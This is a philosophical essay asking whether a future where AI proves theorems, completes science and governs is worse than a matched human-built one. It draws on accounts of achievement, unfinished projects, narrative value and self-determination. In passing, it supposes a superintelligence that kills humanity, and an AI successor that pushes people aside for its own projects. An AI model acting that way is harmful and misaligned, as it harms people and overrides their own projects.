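Rawls's main objection to perfectionism is political. He imagines people choosing the basic principles of their society without knowing what place they will have in it. They hold different views of what is worth doing, so they would not risk their freedom on a standard of excellence that might count against them. He also argues that perfectionism is an insecure foundation for equal liberty, because very unequal rights might produce the most excellence if highly talented people keep producing more as they receive more. Rowthorn shows that even equal talent wouldn't remove the problem. A society of a million people with a million pounds to spend would probably get more great art by giving ten people £100,000 each than by giving everyone £1.

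None of this is a reason against preferring history A. Rawls accepts that one person's work is often clearly better than another's. He rejects using such judgments to assign rights and liberties, but the matched futures are equally just. *The Cambridge Rawls Lexicon*'s entry *Perfectionism* (2015) also says that Rawls's definition of perfectionism is too narrow, because a perfectionist can value everyone's achievements equally.

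But the matching removes only part of the charge of elitism. If five thousand mathematicians prove the theorems, it is odd to credit humanity with them. The farmers who fed the mathematicians worked hard too, but they knew almost nothing about how their wheat would lead to a proof, so on Bradford's account they hardly share in the achievement.

One reply is that great achievements belong to everyone in a looser sense. *Arts, Excellence, and Warranted Self-Respect* argues that a society's excellence can help to justify the self-respect of all its members, including those who contributed nothing to that excellence. Many residents of York, for example, are proud of its cathedral without claiming to have built it. This may be a good answer to elitism, but it doesn't favour human authorship. The article also describes Pakistanis' pride in their country's mountains, which nobody built. If people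 can justifiably draw self-respect from mountains, they can presumably draw it from theorems that AI proved.

An egalitarian perfectionist might even prefer history B. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Spinoza held that understanding is non-competitive, since one person's understanding takes nothing away from anyone else's. Suppose AI tutors help a billion people understand the 60 theorems in B, while only a few thousand specialists in A understand any of the 100. Someone who adds up understanding across people would then have to rank B far ahead.

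### Human excellence and AI excellence

History B contains a hundred brilliant proofs and something that found them. A perfectionist who prefers A needs a reason to discount that brilliance.

Perhaps AI doesn't achieve anything. In 2016 DeepMind's AI program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one. *Artificial achievements* (2023) argues that this victory has the essential features of an achievement as Bradford defines it, and that the achievement was AlphaGo's own. Karlan doubts this in *Human Achievement and Artificial Intelligence*, because Go doesn't seem difficult for a program that can play millions of games in the time a person needs for tens or hundreds, and because AlphaGo probably lacks the kind of beliefs that competence requires.

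Bradford's account is harder to apply to newer systems. An AI agent that works on a proof for days, gives up on one approach and tries another looks more like it is making an effort than AlphaGo did. Whether it really is depends on what effort is, and von Kriegstein complains that Bradford treats effort as a basic notion that needs no analysis.

If AI makes no effort, then A contains a hundred achievements that B lacks, and even an observer with no loyalty to humans has a reason to prefer A. But this reason would disappear if clumsier AI systems had to struggle for their proofs, so, strangely, B would be better the worse its AI was at mathematics. Von Kriegstein raises a similar worry about people. If only effort counts, Michael Phelps's Olympic gold was no more of an achievement for him than swimming a mile in an hour was for an eight-year-old.

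If AI achieves things, the perfectionist can still say that its achievements are worthless because they don't exercise human capacities. *Artificial achievements* raises this possibility as a challenge. This view makes the value of reason depend on its being human, which is hard to believe. Bradford picks out the valuable capacities partly by looking at what humans are like, but, as von Kriegstein reports, she also requires that a capacity be intuitively worth developing. Reason seems worth developing in anything that has it. If so, B may contain as much excellence as A, though not in humans.

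A perfectionist could accept this and appeal to partiality instead. Parents care more about their own child's first steps than about another child's, and humans may care more about human excellence without thinking that it is better. Partiality would explain why humans prefer A, but A would then be the better history only for us. Human nature perfectionists also have trouble explaining why people should take a special interest even in their own development. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if what matters is that someone develops human nature, it is a bit of a mystery why my own development should matter more to me than anyone else's.

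### Games, art and a locked vault

People in history B have no theorems left to prove, but they still have will, reason and plenty of time. They can play Go, write novels and climb mountains. These activities have real value on Bradford's account, which doesn't require them to produce anything useful. She points out that people already bake their own bread and brew their own beer when they could easily buy better.

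Experience with machines so far supports this reply. According to *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024), superhuman machines have hardly harmed sport. The Go player Lee Sedol did retire in 2019, saying that even the best human player now faces "an entity that cannot be defeated". Karlan answers that a fighter jet does not diminish the fastest human sprinter's achievement. Being the best Go player, human or machine, may have some value, but most of the value was in the games themselves.

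Other writers reject the fear that worthwhile work will run out. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) partly replies to the author's colleague Gregory Conti, who fears that AI will destroy opportunities for meaningful achievement, and objects that he assumes machines will exhaust everything worth doing. In *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, Scripter (2024) distinguishes between the claim that automation may remove some achievements from work and the stronger claim that it will leave fewer on balance, and argues against the second.

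This is a good answer to the worry that individuals will have nothing difficult to do. It also works for groups, since a city that didn't need another cathedral could still spend two centuries building one by hand. But games don't connect human effort to a better world. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* explains that the philosopher John Danaher calls the loss of this connection the severance problem. Bradford also thinks an achievement is more valuable if its product is valuable, so curing a disease is a more valuable achievement than an equally hard climb. The cure exists in both matched futures, but it is the product of human effort only in the human-built one.

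We can test how much this connection matters by changing the hundred theorems example. Suppose AI proves all 100 in an afternoon and locks the proofs in a vault. Nobody urgently needs them, so the delay harms no one. Humans then spend three centuries proving the theorems themselves, with the same effort, skill and teamwork as in history A. A critic could compare them to weightlifters with numbed fingers, who make their task harder for no good reason, and a defender to climbers who turn down the helicopter. On Bradford's account, they achieve just as much as the people in history A.

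Readers who feel that the vault spoils the achievement must care that humans were first, or that nobody would have had the theorems without humans. Neither depends on how well people used their abilities. Readers who don't mind the vault have much less reason to fear that AI will end collective excellence, provided people can resist opening it.

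## The case from humanity's unfinished projects

In *On maximizing happiness* (1978), the philosopher Jonathan Bennett wrote that it would be "a shame if the story stopped soon", since human history has been exciting and some of its long-term endeavours are unfinished. Bennett denied that the happiness of merely possible people gives anyone a reason to create them, so he couldn't appeal to the common view that extinction would be bad because it would prevent a vast number of happy lives. He regarded his wish for humanity to continue as a personal preference, which Knutzen tries to turn into an argument.

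The argument is about extinction rather than who does the work, but it bears on the matched futures because AI could complete projects that humans began. Mathematicians who re-prove theorems that AI has locked in a vault may achieve as much as the original discoverers could have, but they don't advance mathematics. If it matters that humanity itself advances its great projects, the human-built future has an advantage that no number of climbs, games or re-proved theorems can replace.

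### Projects with a goal

Only some human projects have an end goal. Science, as Knutzen describes it, aims at a systematic comprehension of nature. People may never reach that goal, because nature may not be fully comprehensible or human minds may be too limited, but they can tell that they are closer than in 1600. Art has no such goal. Picasso reportedly said, after visiting the cave paintings at Lascaux, that we had learned nothing in twelve thousand years. People can keep making art, but it makes no sense to ask when they will complete it.

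Knutzen distinguishes perpetuation-value, the value of keeping something going, from progress-value, the value of getting closer to a worthwhile goal. Samuel Scheffler's account of why future generations matter, for example, mainly concerns preserving what people already care about. A civilization that repeated the same excellent customs for a million years would have plenty of perpetuation-value but no progress-value.

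The goal has to be worth reaching. A climber halfway up a mountain has a reason to go on only if there is something good about finishing, such as the accomplishment or the experience. Knutzen also thinks that only nonmoral goals, such as knowledge, can explain why history should continue. Feeding the hungry may be more urgent than launching another space probe, but it is a reason to make sure that whatever people exist have enough to eat, not a reason for there to be people in the future. Finding out whether there is intelligent life elsewhere might be a reason for history to continue.

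Progress-value can run out, because a complete science can't become more complete, whereas total happiness can always increase if there are more happy people. So if humanity had never taken on any project with a goal, or had finished them all, its extinction would involve no loss of this kind. Knutzen admits that this sounds implausible. He replies that extinction could be bad for several reasons, and he is describing only one of them.

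### The relay race

Knutzen compares science to a relay race, in which only one runner crosses the line but the whole team wins. If the race lasted several lifetimes, the early runners would be dead by the end but would still belong to the winning team. In the same way, an astronomer who died in 1650 could share in a theory that someone completes in 2400.

This idea partly answers Kant's puzzle about the generations who work on a building they will never live in. They share in its completion if somebody completes it. The idea also doesn't require humanity to be a being with interests of its own, since a runner can want her team to win without thinking the team matters apart from its members.

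Knutzen says it would be "strangely narcissistic" to care about humanity's future achievements mainly because of one's own small contribution. He also answers the objection that science has mostly belonged to privileged classes in a few cultures. He says it can be bad for extinction to cut a project short even if the project isn't universally shared. That is enough for his purposes, but the worry about elitism remains, because his runners earn their share only through "appropriate participation".

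### Meaning without extra welfare

Knutzen argues that completing science would matter even if it made nobody better off, because it would make humanity's history more meaningful. He proposes collective meaningfulness as a value of a group's history, analogous to the meaning in one person's life but not a sum of the meaning in many lives.

He separates it from individual meaning by imagining that, a million years from now, physical limits have halted cultural progress. People still have friends, contemplate the quantum world and make art, so their lives may be full of meaning. But nothing new of any importance will ever happen, and in that sense their future isn't very meaningful.

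He separates meaning from welfare by imagining that science advances without making anyone better off. He still finds meaning in the prospect that people will one day have a unified theory of all physical forces, without needing to know how happy those people will be. He also imagines a choice between a long future with little cultural development and a shorter one in which humanity reaches its full potential. Average welfare is the same in both, so the longer future contains more total welfare. This looks like a real choice between welfare and meaning, which it couldn't be if meaning were just total welfare.

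These examples show that we can think about meaning and welfare separately, but not that collective meaning is worth anything. A committed welfarist will say that the unified theory is worthless if it benefits nobody. Knutzen partly shares this worry, and compares it to the pointlessness of a pattern of lights that nobody will ever see. His verdict is also hard to apply to the matched futures. His example holds welfare constant but not knowledge, so someone might prefer the future with the unified theory just because people in it know more. That reason can't favor either of the matched futures, since both contain the theory.

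### Meaning as engagement

In *Meaningful Lives and Meaningful Futures*, Masny (2025) accepts for the sake of argument that humanity's history can be meaningful, and asks what would follow if this meaning resembled the meaning in a person's life. Masny uses the philosopher Susan Wolf's account of individual meaning because Knutzen seems to have had it in mind.

Wolf (2007) argues in *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters* that meaning arises when people love something worthy of love and engage with it in a positive way. Her main example is Sisyphus, whom the gods condemned to roll a stone uphill for ever. In Richard Taylor's version, the gods take pity on him and inject him with a substance that makes him love rolling stones. Wolf thinks his life still lacks something, because nothing comes of his work. She then supposes that the rolling stone scares away vultures that would otherwise attack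 a nearby town. If Sisyphus neither knows nor cares about the town, this doesn't give his life meaning either. So the activity must have some value and the person must care about it. The person must also create, protect, promote or honour the valuable thing, or actively affirm it in some other way, rather than just approve of it from a distance.

In another essay, Wolf calls her example of passivity the Blob. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Wolf on the Meaning of Life* describes the Blob as someone who spends day after day in "hazy passivity", watching sitcoms and drinking beer.

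Masny argues that if humanity's history gets its meaning from engagement, the meaning need never run out. Art and justice contribute to it, as science does. Builders can finish the Sagrada Família, a church in Barcelona begun more than 140 years ago, but people will go on creating art. Most countries have outlawed slavery, but it continues covertly in many places, and even keeping the existing laws in force takes constant effort.

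Masny's argument also doesn't require humanity to have any projects under way. A species that had never attempted science, art or reform would be a collective Blob, and Masny thinks it would have a reason to start, just as a person with an empty life does. On Knutzen's view, such a species has no unfinished projects and so no reason of this kind to survive.

Knutzen and Masny also disagree about time. Knutzen objects that people who care only about total welfare would have to prefer one enormous generation to a trillion smaller ones if it contained more happiness. Masny replies that the same is true of meaning. Billions of people might complete science in fifty years, or equally many might complete it in five thousand, and if their engagement and collaboration were the same, the two histories seem equally meaningful. On Masny's view, we expect a longer future to contain more meaning only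 because science takes a long time.

Masny concludes that either collective meaning resembles individual meaning and Knutzen has described it wrongly, or Knutzen has described it correctly and needs a new account of what collective meaning is. But neither Masny nor Knutzen explains how a project that engages many people comes to engage humanity. For example, a billion people could each be absorbed in restoring their own house without humanity being engaged in anything.

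### AI completes science

Neither Knutzen nor Masny discusses AI. Suppose that by 2100 humans have worked out most of a complete theory of nature. In one future, they finish it themselves in 2400. In the other, AI systems finish it in 2101 and write excellent textbooks, and by 2400 people understand the theory just as well as people in the first future do.

If completion is what matters, AI can supply it three centuries early. In 1925, about twenty dog-sled drivers relayed diphtheria antitoxin to Nome, Alaska, during an outbreak. Nobody there would have minded if a plane had flown it the last fifty miles. But a team in a relay race would be disqualified for using a motorbike on the last leg. Knutzen doesn't say whether science is more like the delivery to Nome or the race.

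Several of his sentences suggest that it is like the relay to Nome. He writes that important cultural endeavours should "be brought to completion", without saying who should complete them. He says it would be "a great and wonderful thing to possess systematic comprehension of nature", and people can possess something they didn't make. He also insists that there is no reason to complete a valueless project, which makes the reason for completing one depend largely on its goal. His complaint about narcissism, though he directs it only at individuals, could also apply to a species that cared too much about its own part in science.

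Other sentences suggest that humans must reach comprehension themselves. The same sentence that praises the possession of comprehension also calls reaching it "an awesome achievement", and it would be odd to congratulate humanity on an achievement of AI. Knutzen also explains what he means by the judgment that further progress in science would be meaningful, which is that "some future human beings carry the baton forward", no matter which ones. Taken literally, this rules out AI, because if AI carries the baton, no human does.

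That phrase is a weak basis for an argument. Knutzen compares a future in which humans continue science with one without humans. Nobody else in his examples is available to finish science, so he has no reason to distinguish between "science gets finished" and "humans finish science".

Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, lists the "unfinished business argument" among the reasons for thinking that extinction would be bad even apart from the deaths it involved, and gives a complete scientific theory as an example of such business. If a superintelligence killed everyone and then completed the theory, the killing would still be an atrocity. But if the argument concerns only completion, the part of the loss it covers would be gone. Anyone who thinks that humanity's business would still be unfinished must think that finishing it requires something of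 humans.

They might require only that humans understand the theory. Since the goal of science is comprehension, a theory that no human comprehends arguably leaves humanity's project incomplete. Knutzen's worry about what "finite minds like ours can grasp" makes sense only if he means human comprehension. This requirement would explain what is missing after the superintelligence has killed everyone, but it gives no advantage to the human-built future, where people understand the theory no better. Anyone who prefers that future because of humanity's unfinished projects has to think that humans should do at least some of the work of finishing them.

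### Would humanity become a Blob?

Masny's account seems to give a clearer reason to prefer the human-built future, since it holds that meaning comes from engagement, and AI can't be engaged on our behalf. A species that only received and admired a finished science would be passive, a little like the Blob watching television, however good the science was.

But people can still engage with a finished science. Wolf's list of ways to engage with something valuable includes creating it, protecting it, promoting it and honouring it. People who spend ten years mastering the theory, argue about how best to teach it and build museums of its history are doing the last three. They would resemble the Blob only if they ignored the science. They would also still have art and politics, unless AI took over those as well. So on Masny's account, the AI-built future is worse only if its people are less engaged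 in worthwhile collective projects overall. If they put as much into theatre and reform as their counterparts put into physics, it is hard to see what Masny could object to.

AI takes meaning away from science by leaving people out, and its speed isn't a problem in itself. If fifty years of science can be as meaningful as five thousand, one year could be too, provided enough people took part. Banning AI from physics to make the work last longer would add no meaning if it only spread the same amount of human engagement over more generations.

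There may also be a limit to how much meaning anyone needs. Knutzen quotes an earlier essay in which Wolf says that once a life is meaningful enough, there may be no self-interested reason to add more meaning. Masny leaves open whether the same is true of history. If it is, perhaps humanity had done enough by 2100 and could hand over the rest without losing much. But that conclusion may be too hasty, because if someone cured a terrible disease at forty and then watched sitcoms until eighty, we might well call her life meaningful and still think she had wasted half of it.

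Another of Wolf's examples, which MIT OpenCourseWare lists under the heading "Bankrupt", seems closer to the situation of the people who were working when AI took over. A scientist is weeks away from completing her life's work when someone else announces a breakthrough that makes it useless. The last generation of human physicists might be in her position. Earlier generations would not be, because the AI systems learned from their discoveries. Whether Newton has a share in the completed theory depends on whether a team counts as winning a race if its own machine helps it finish.

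In *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, Lederman writes that he once feared AI would use up discoveries, which are scarce because a place can be seen for the first time only once. He has since decided that being first doesn't matter. If we learned that an alien had discovered penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming, we wouldn't think less of Fleming's life, because he was the one who relieved human suffering. This is a good argument against caring about priority, but it depends on the alien having kept penicillin to itself. If the alien had delivered the drug to every hospital in 1900, Fleming's discovery would not have relieved that suffering, and Lederman's example gives us no reason to think that this wouldn't matter to Fleming's life.

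Lederman still expects to lose the feeling of being part of humanity's advancement of knowledge. He has it now, though he works in what he calls a backwater, because he understands enough of what the leading researchers are doing. He fears that the work of advanced AI would be too alien for him to understand even that much. Good textbooks might help, but they might also leave people feeling like an audience.

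### New projects and make-work

If AI completes science, humans might start something else. Knutzen allows that people can add new projects to humanity's agenda, but his argument gives them no reason to do so. He says he is claiming only that it would be good to make progress on important projects people have already begun, not that it would be good for there to be more achievements. A new project may create new unfinished business, but it can't make up for humans not having finished the old one. Masny's account is more encouraging because it gives a humanity with nothing to do a reason to find a new project.

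But AI might finish the new projects too. Some would be safe because they consist of people doing something themselves. Lederman describes the dialects of Val Camonica, a valley in the Italian Alps, where neighbouring villages have different words for chestnut-flour porridge. AI could record every word, but a dialect survives only if people speak it. Similarly, AI could enforce laws against slavery but couldn't respect other people on our behalf. Most projects like these have no end, so they fit Masny's account much better than Knutzen's.

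Other projects would be safe only because people agreed not to use AI. The philosopher Bernard Suits argued that "voluntary attempts to overcome unnecessary obstacles" could give people a purpose when they no longer needed to work. Suits called these games, while Lederman prefers "artificial projects", since they include the races to the South Pole as well as chess. *According to the Map, We’ve Only Gone Four Inches* describes one of Suits's utopians, who chooses to discover scientific information by old-fashioned experiment instead of looking it up in the computers.

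A project with no point beyond keeping people busy would fail on both Knutzen's and Wolf's accounts. Knutzen sees no reason to complete something valueless, and Wolf doubts that a man who lives to copy out *War and Peace* by hand has a meaningful life, however fulfilled he feels. But people can choose a valuable project for a poor reason. The US government set up the Federal Writers' Project in 1935 mainly to give unemployed writers work. Its writers recorded the memories of more than two thousand formerly enslaved people, and historians still use the interviews. Similarly, if a government commissioned a cathedral to cure boredom, the cathedral could still be valuable, and its builders might come to care about it for its own sake.

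It is harder to say whether rediscovering science would count, because the knowledge already exists. Wolf thinks that basketball has value whether or not a particular person is interested in it, but that sudoku probably doesn't, and she doesn't say exactly what makes the difference. Reconstructing relativity from experiments, in a team, over many years, seems to have at least as strong a claim to this kind of value as basketball. On Masny's account, it could therefore add some meaning to humanity's history, but on Knutzen's it would add none, because the experimenters would be repeating a part of the project that was already finished.

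## The narrative case: whether a civilization's history can have a good shape

Someone who doesn't mind whether humans or AIs finish science might still care how a history's successes grow out of earlier efforts. Narrative value is value that depends on how earlier and later events in a life or history relate to one another, not only on how good each period is. If histories can have it, the human-built future may be better than the AI-built one even though both are equally pleasant to live in.

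### Shape and story in one life

Philosophers developed this idea for individual lives. *Well-Being and Time* (Velleman, 1991) compares a life that begins with a deprived childhood and ends in success with one that begins blissfully and ends in misery. Every moment in one life has an equally good moment in the other, yet most people would say the improving life is better. Franz Brentano called the principle behind this judgment *bonum progressionis*. *Meaningfulness and Time* (Kauppinen) explains that Brentano thought a process from bad to good was preferable to its reverse, even if both contained the same sum of goods.

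Velleman doubts that timing alone explains the preference. Suppose a politician toils in obscurity for years, then either wins high office or wins the lottery and retires. His life might improve by the same amount either way, but the election would reward his toil, while the lottery win would make it unnecessary. Similarly, someone who has suffered a tragedy could learn a lesson from it, or an equally valuable one from an encyclopedia. The lesson from the encyclopedia would only offset the misfortune, whereas the lesson from the tragedy would redeem it by making it the source of something good, even though it was just as bad at the time.

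Kauppinen separates the shape of a life from its story more sharply. James, a night janitor, finds ten million dollars and spends the next decade enjoying Manhattan's nightlife. Maria works her way up from night classes to a professorship and several scientific breakthroughs. Their welfare rises in the same way, but Kauppinen thinks Maria has the better life. Joan founds a clinic for the poor, loses it when soldiers burn it down, and ends up in a dreary night job. Kauppinen ranks even Joan's life above James's, although hers gets worse and his gets better.

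In *The Significance of a Life's Shape*, Dorsey (2015) considers five explanations of why an upward slope seems good. It may have good effects, such as sparing people regret, or people may simply want it. Good things may count for more when they come later. The slope may be good in itself, or it may only be a sign of something else, such as success in a long-term project. Dorsey defends the last explanation, and thinks a weekend that begins with a hangover and ends with a party is no better than one with the party first. It would be better if later goods counted for more or slopes were good in themselves.

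Dorsey also compares Jack McKeon, a baseball manager who won the World Series in his seventies, with John Riggins, a football player whose best year came at thirty-three. Riggins's life is no worse for peaking early, because both men achieved what they set out to do.

### Two, four, six, eight

Suppose one civilization's welfare over four centuries is 2, 4, 6 and 8, and another's is 8, 6, 4 and 2. Both add up to 20, so anyone who prefers the first must care about something other than the total. Perhaps later centuries count for more. If we multiply the four centuries by 1, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, the rising history scores 24 and the falling one 22.

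In *The Shape of History*, Masny rejects both this explanation and the idea that an upward pattern is good in itself. Masny considers a history in which people live like mayflies, with each generation dying before the next hatches and leaving nothing behind. Storms and earthquakes slowly become rarer, so each generation is better off than the last. Masny thinks that this history is no better than one in which the disasters become more frequent. If improvement were good in itself, we could also make a history better in one way just by harming people. For example, a civilization with a welfare of 8 in every century would be better in one way if welfare in its first three centuries fell to 2, 4 and 6.

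Shape can't settle the question of authorship for a simpler reason, too. Suppose two histories both run 2, 4, 6, 8, but people bring about each improvement themselves in the first, and AI gives it to them in the second. Any formula that uses only the numbers and their order will give both histories the same score. Anyone who thinks the human-built history is better has to look at how its centuries are connected.

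For example, in 1854 cholera killed about six hundred people around Broad Street in London, and the physician John Snow used the pattern of deaths to argue that the disease spread through water. His work helped later generations see why cities needed clean water. In a gift version of this history, just as many people die, but AI supplies the pipes and sewers from its own knowledge of chemistry. It saves as many lives as Snow's successors did, but nobody learns anything from the outbreak.

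*The Narrative Calculus* (Kauppinen 2014) offers a rough way to score such differences in a single life. An event's narrative value is its contribution to a person's goals, multiplied by the value of those goals and by how much the person deserves success for using their own abilities. A farmer who works day and night on his rice paddy deserves his harvest more than one who gets a harvest because ducks happened to spread his grain and a neighbour's cows happened to fertilize his field.

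We could apply the same formula to a city's clean water. Suppose a new reservoir contributes 1 to a goal worth 8. If people designed and built the reservoir, we might put their desert at 0.9, which gives a narrative value of 7.2. If AI gave it to them, we might put their desert at 0.1, which gives 0.8. These numbers are invented, and Kauppinen admits there is no algorithm for choosing them. But the example shows how two histories with the same welfare in every century could differ in narrative value.

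### Is this just achievement again?

According to the National Humanities Center's *Narrative and Personal Good* (2010), people who connect narrative with a person's good think they are making a distinctive claim, not just using a fancy metaphor. Dorsey's explanation casts some doubt on whether the claim is distinctive. If an upward slope is only a sign of successful projects, the narrative case may just repeat the earlier arguments about achievement and unfinished projects in more literary language.

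Kauppinen argues that an effort can gain value by contributing to a goal that nobody had at the time. In 1669 the alchemist Hennig Brand boiled down large quantities of urine in the hope of making gold, and discovered phosphorus. His own project failed, and he wasn't part of a shared project to develop modern chemistry, but later chemists built on what he found. If AI had instead supplied all of chemistry without using anything the alchemists had learned, Brand's effort would have been in vain. Bradford's account of achievement and Knutzen's argument about unfinished projects both have trouble explaining why that would be a pity.

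### Nobody lives through a history

Humanity can't remember its early struggles, learn from them and plan what to do next, as a person can, and this difference matters under Velleman's own theory. Velleman argues that a cow can do well or badly at particular moments, but that its life as a whole can't be good or bad for it. He holds that nothing can be good for a creature that is unable to care about it, and a cow can't care about the order in which good things happen to it because it can't think of itself as lasting through time. If this is right, no sequence of centuries can be better for humanity than another, because humanity can't care about its history either.

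Individual people can care about humanity's history. Kauppinen discusses two gay men, one of whom lives through a change from exclusion to acceptance and the other through the reverse. Neither did anything to bring the change about, but Kauppinen suggests that when people identify with a group, their lives may gain or lose value along with its story. Narrative value would then benefit individual people. But that benefit would be part of their welfare, which is already equal in the matched futures, so it would not help the defender of the human-built future.

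The defender also cannot say that the people in the AI-built future would have been better off in the human-built one. Kahane points out in *History and Persons* that even small changes to the past would have changed who was born afterwards. Soon after the two futures diverge, they will contain almost entirely different people.

The defender could reply that a well-connected history is good without being good for anyone. Masny compares histories in this impersonal way, by asking which one a god should choose to create. But this reply makes it harder to answer the philosopher Fred Feldman, who suspects that people who admire improving lives are responding to a kind of beauty. With a single life, we can test this suspicion by asking what we would want for someone we love. A life of unbroken success might be dull to read about, but as Kauppinen says, that doesn't make it worse to live. We can't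 apply this test to a history whose value isn't value for anyone, so it is harder to rule out that we prefer hard-won progress only because it makes a better story.

Learning from misfortune also works differently when the misfortune is someone else's. Velleman thinks that a lesson from your own tragedy can cancel the harm it did to your life as a whole. Masny objects that people today have learned a lot from centuries of racial and sexual discrimination, but that this doesn't cancel what the victims suffered. Similarly, the people who died near Broad Street gained nothing from Snow's discovery. The defender should therefore claim only that history is better than it would have been if nobody had learned from these deaths, even though they were just as bad for the people who died. This is plausible, although someone who cares only about welfare will say that the lesson was good only because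 it saved lives, and that AI saved as many.

### Who makes the plot?

Galen Strawson argued in "Against Narrativity" (2004) that not everyone experiences life as a story, and that nobody needs to do so to live well. Nautilus' *Don't Treat Your Life as a Project* describes one of his examples, Iris Murdoch, who was a civil servant, then a philosopher and finally a full-time novelist. Her life was full of things worth doing, and it didn't need a plot to connect them. People who think of their lives as heading for a climax also risk never reaching it.

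The philosopher Louis Mink wrote in 1970 that "stories are not lived but told". The historian Hayden White argued in the same decade that events have no plots of their own and historians choose plots for them. In White's example, Jules Michelet described the French Revolution as a romance and Alexis de Tocqueville as a tragedy, though neither knew more of the facts than the other. If White is right, a rise in welfare from 2 to 8 is a triumph only when someone tells it as one. A historian in the AI-built future could write an equally good story about humanity's escape from drudgery.

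Mink also argued that stories don't combine into a larger story the way lists of facts combine into a longer list. Historians can add facts about Poland to a list of facts about Peru and get one longer list, but if they put a story about Peru next to a story about Poland, they still have two stories. This is a problem for anyone who hopes, like Kant, to find one plot in the history of the whole species.

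Jean-Paul Sartre made a similar complaint, that people impose order on their lives when they talk about them. Kauppinen replies that people set goals, run into obstacles and succeed or fail before anyone tells a story about it. Kauppinen thinks the value lies in these relations between events, not in the stories, so someone like Murdoch can have a life with plenty of narrative value without thinking of it as a narrative.

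The same answer works for some of history. In 1716 Edmond Halley urged future astronomers to watch Venus cross the Sun in 1761 and 1769 to work out the distance to the Sun. He was about sixty and knew he would be dead by then. Expeditions travelled across the world to make the observations. No single person lived through the whole story, and it didn't need a narrator, only for Halley to leave a plan and for others to understand it and carry it out. If friendly aliens had announced the distance to the Sun in 1760, Halley's plan would have been unnecessary, whatever story historians told about it.

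So a history can have a story without having a single subject, as long as causes and intentions connect one generation to the next. But this only shows that parts of history have stories. A civilization's welfare might rise from 2 to 8 because of a thousand unrelated efforts. The defender may need only the partial stories. If Murdoch's life could be good without a single plot, a history might be good because it contains many stories like Halley's, and the human-built future presumably contains more of them. But the links between generations don't establish whether such stories make a history better or only more interesting.

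### A gift from one's own creation

Comparing AI to a lottery win or to friendly aliens leaves out that humans made it. Since AI systems learned from human discoveries, Halley's and Snow's efforts helped bring about the AI-built future too, though in a way nobody expected. An inventor who retires on patent royalties may work as little as a lottery winner, but has a better claim to the money.

Humanity's career might then resemble that of John Riggins, who became a sports broadcaster after he stopped playing football. Humans would do their greatest work early, by building AI, and then have a long and pleasant retirement. Dorsey wouldn't count the early peak against Riggins, partly because it was appropriate to the career he chose. Football players have to stop while they are young, but humans in the matched futures don't. In one of those futures, they carry on for centuries and do just as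 well as the AI.

Being succeeded by one's own creation can still be a good ending. A woman who founds a school may be delighted when her former pupils run it better than she did. It helps if she meant to hand it over and they continue the work she cared about. An AI that pushed people aside or dropped their projects for its own would be a much worse successor.

Masny's own explanation of why the shape of history matters also emphasizes continuing what people valued. Masny thinks declining histories are usually worse because people in them fail to preserve valuable things such as equality, art and shared endeavours. In one example, a society becomes equal because it happens to discover resources that mostly help the poor. In another, an equal society neglects its equality until it is lost. Nobody in either society learns from mistakes or is rewarded for earlier struggles, yet the second history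 seems worse.

On this account, a gift is not bad in itself. An AI that made a society equal would be like the lucky discovery. Masny thinks that preserving an endeavour like the fight against malaria means carrying it forward, so it would be bad if people let science lapse because AI was better at it. But if AI carries science forward instead, it is less clear that anyone has let it lapse. Masny's account covers non-human cultures as well as human ones, so it gives no obvious reason to insist that the scientists be human.

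How much of the story remains humanity's own depends on what the AI does. Kauppinen illustrates the structure of stories with a princess who wants to rescue a prince from a dragon. The dragon burns her ladder, so she gets a giant eagle to carry her up to the dragon's lair, where she kills the dragon. The eagle's help doesn't lessen her achievement. But if the eagle killed the dragon while she waited at home, she would hardly be the main character, which was Yudkowsky's complaint about the humans in the Culture. Even then, she would deserve more credit if she had hatched the eagle and taught it to fight, though her great-granddaughters, who inherited the eagle and never met a dragon, would deserve none.

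## The political case: self-determination at the scale of humanity

People who don't care about the shape of history may still think that India would have been right to want independence even if the British had governed it well. They believe that a group should control its own political and social life, which philosophers call collective self-determination. If good government by foreigners lacks something, good government by AI may lack the same thing.

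### Freedom as a gift

In *A Few Words on Non-Intervention* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that a free country usually shouldn't help another people overthrow a native tyrant. He thought people become capable of freedom by struggling for it, so freedom that foreigners hand them won't last. Like Lessing's worry about revelation, this argument is no reason to refuse a gift that does last.

Mill also thought this rule protected only civilized nations. He had worked for the East India Company for thirty-five years and believed that foreign rule could benefit people he called "barbarians". An AI far wiser than any human could apply that exception to everyone. A defender of human self-rule therefore needs a reason that doesn't depend on how competent people are.

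The political theorist Michael Walzer offered such a reason, although Beaumont calls his use of Mill highly selective. In *The Moral Standing of States*, Walzer (1980) imagines that revolutionaries in Algeria promise a secular democracy but create a military dictatorship and a religious republic, which represses its opponents and returns women to the authority of men. The regime is brutal, but it has deep roots in Algerian history. The Swedish government has a chemical that, if put in Algeria's water, would turn all Algerians into Swedish-style social democrats. They would forget their old political and religious culture without any sense of loss, and would know how to create a regime that respected everyone's rights. Walzer is certain that the Swedes should not use it, because Algerians value their own religion and politics, and Swedish values can't override that.

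The chemical is a poor test of authorship, even though it avoids the usual objection to invasions, that people die. It destroys a culture, which someone could regret as they might regret the death of a language. It also tampers with people's minds without their permission, which would be wrong even if it changed only their taste in food. And once the Algerians have drunk the water, they do all the difficult work of building the new regime themselves, though with minds that the Swedes have designed. In the AI-built future, by contrast, people keep their own minds but AI does the work.

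Walzer's discussion of Nicaragua comes closer. In 1978 the Sandinista rebels lost their first campaign against the Somoza government. Before they won the next summer, they negotiated a much broader alliance and had to make commitments about the kind of regime they would create. Walzer argues that if a foreign army had rescued them in 1978, this bargaining would have stopped, and the foreigners and their favourite faction would have decided what the new regime was like. That would have violated the right of Nicaraguans to shape their own institutions, even though nobody had altered their minds. But the foreigners' regime might also have suited Nicaraguans less well, which is another reason to object to it.

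In *The Possibility of Democratic Autonomy*, Lovett and Zuehl describe a case where this reason is absent too. A reliable deity creates an algorithm that takes in current social conditions and produces perfectly just laws, and a country could replace its legislature with it. Lovett and Zuehl think that a society as unjust as ours would have strong reasons to make this change, but would still lose something. The loss can't be that some people gain power over others, since everyone is equally powerless under the algorithm.

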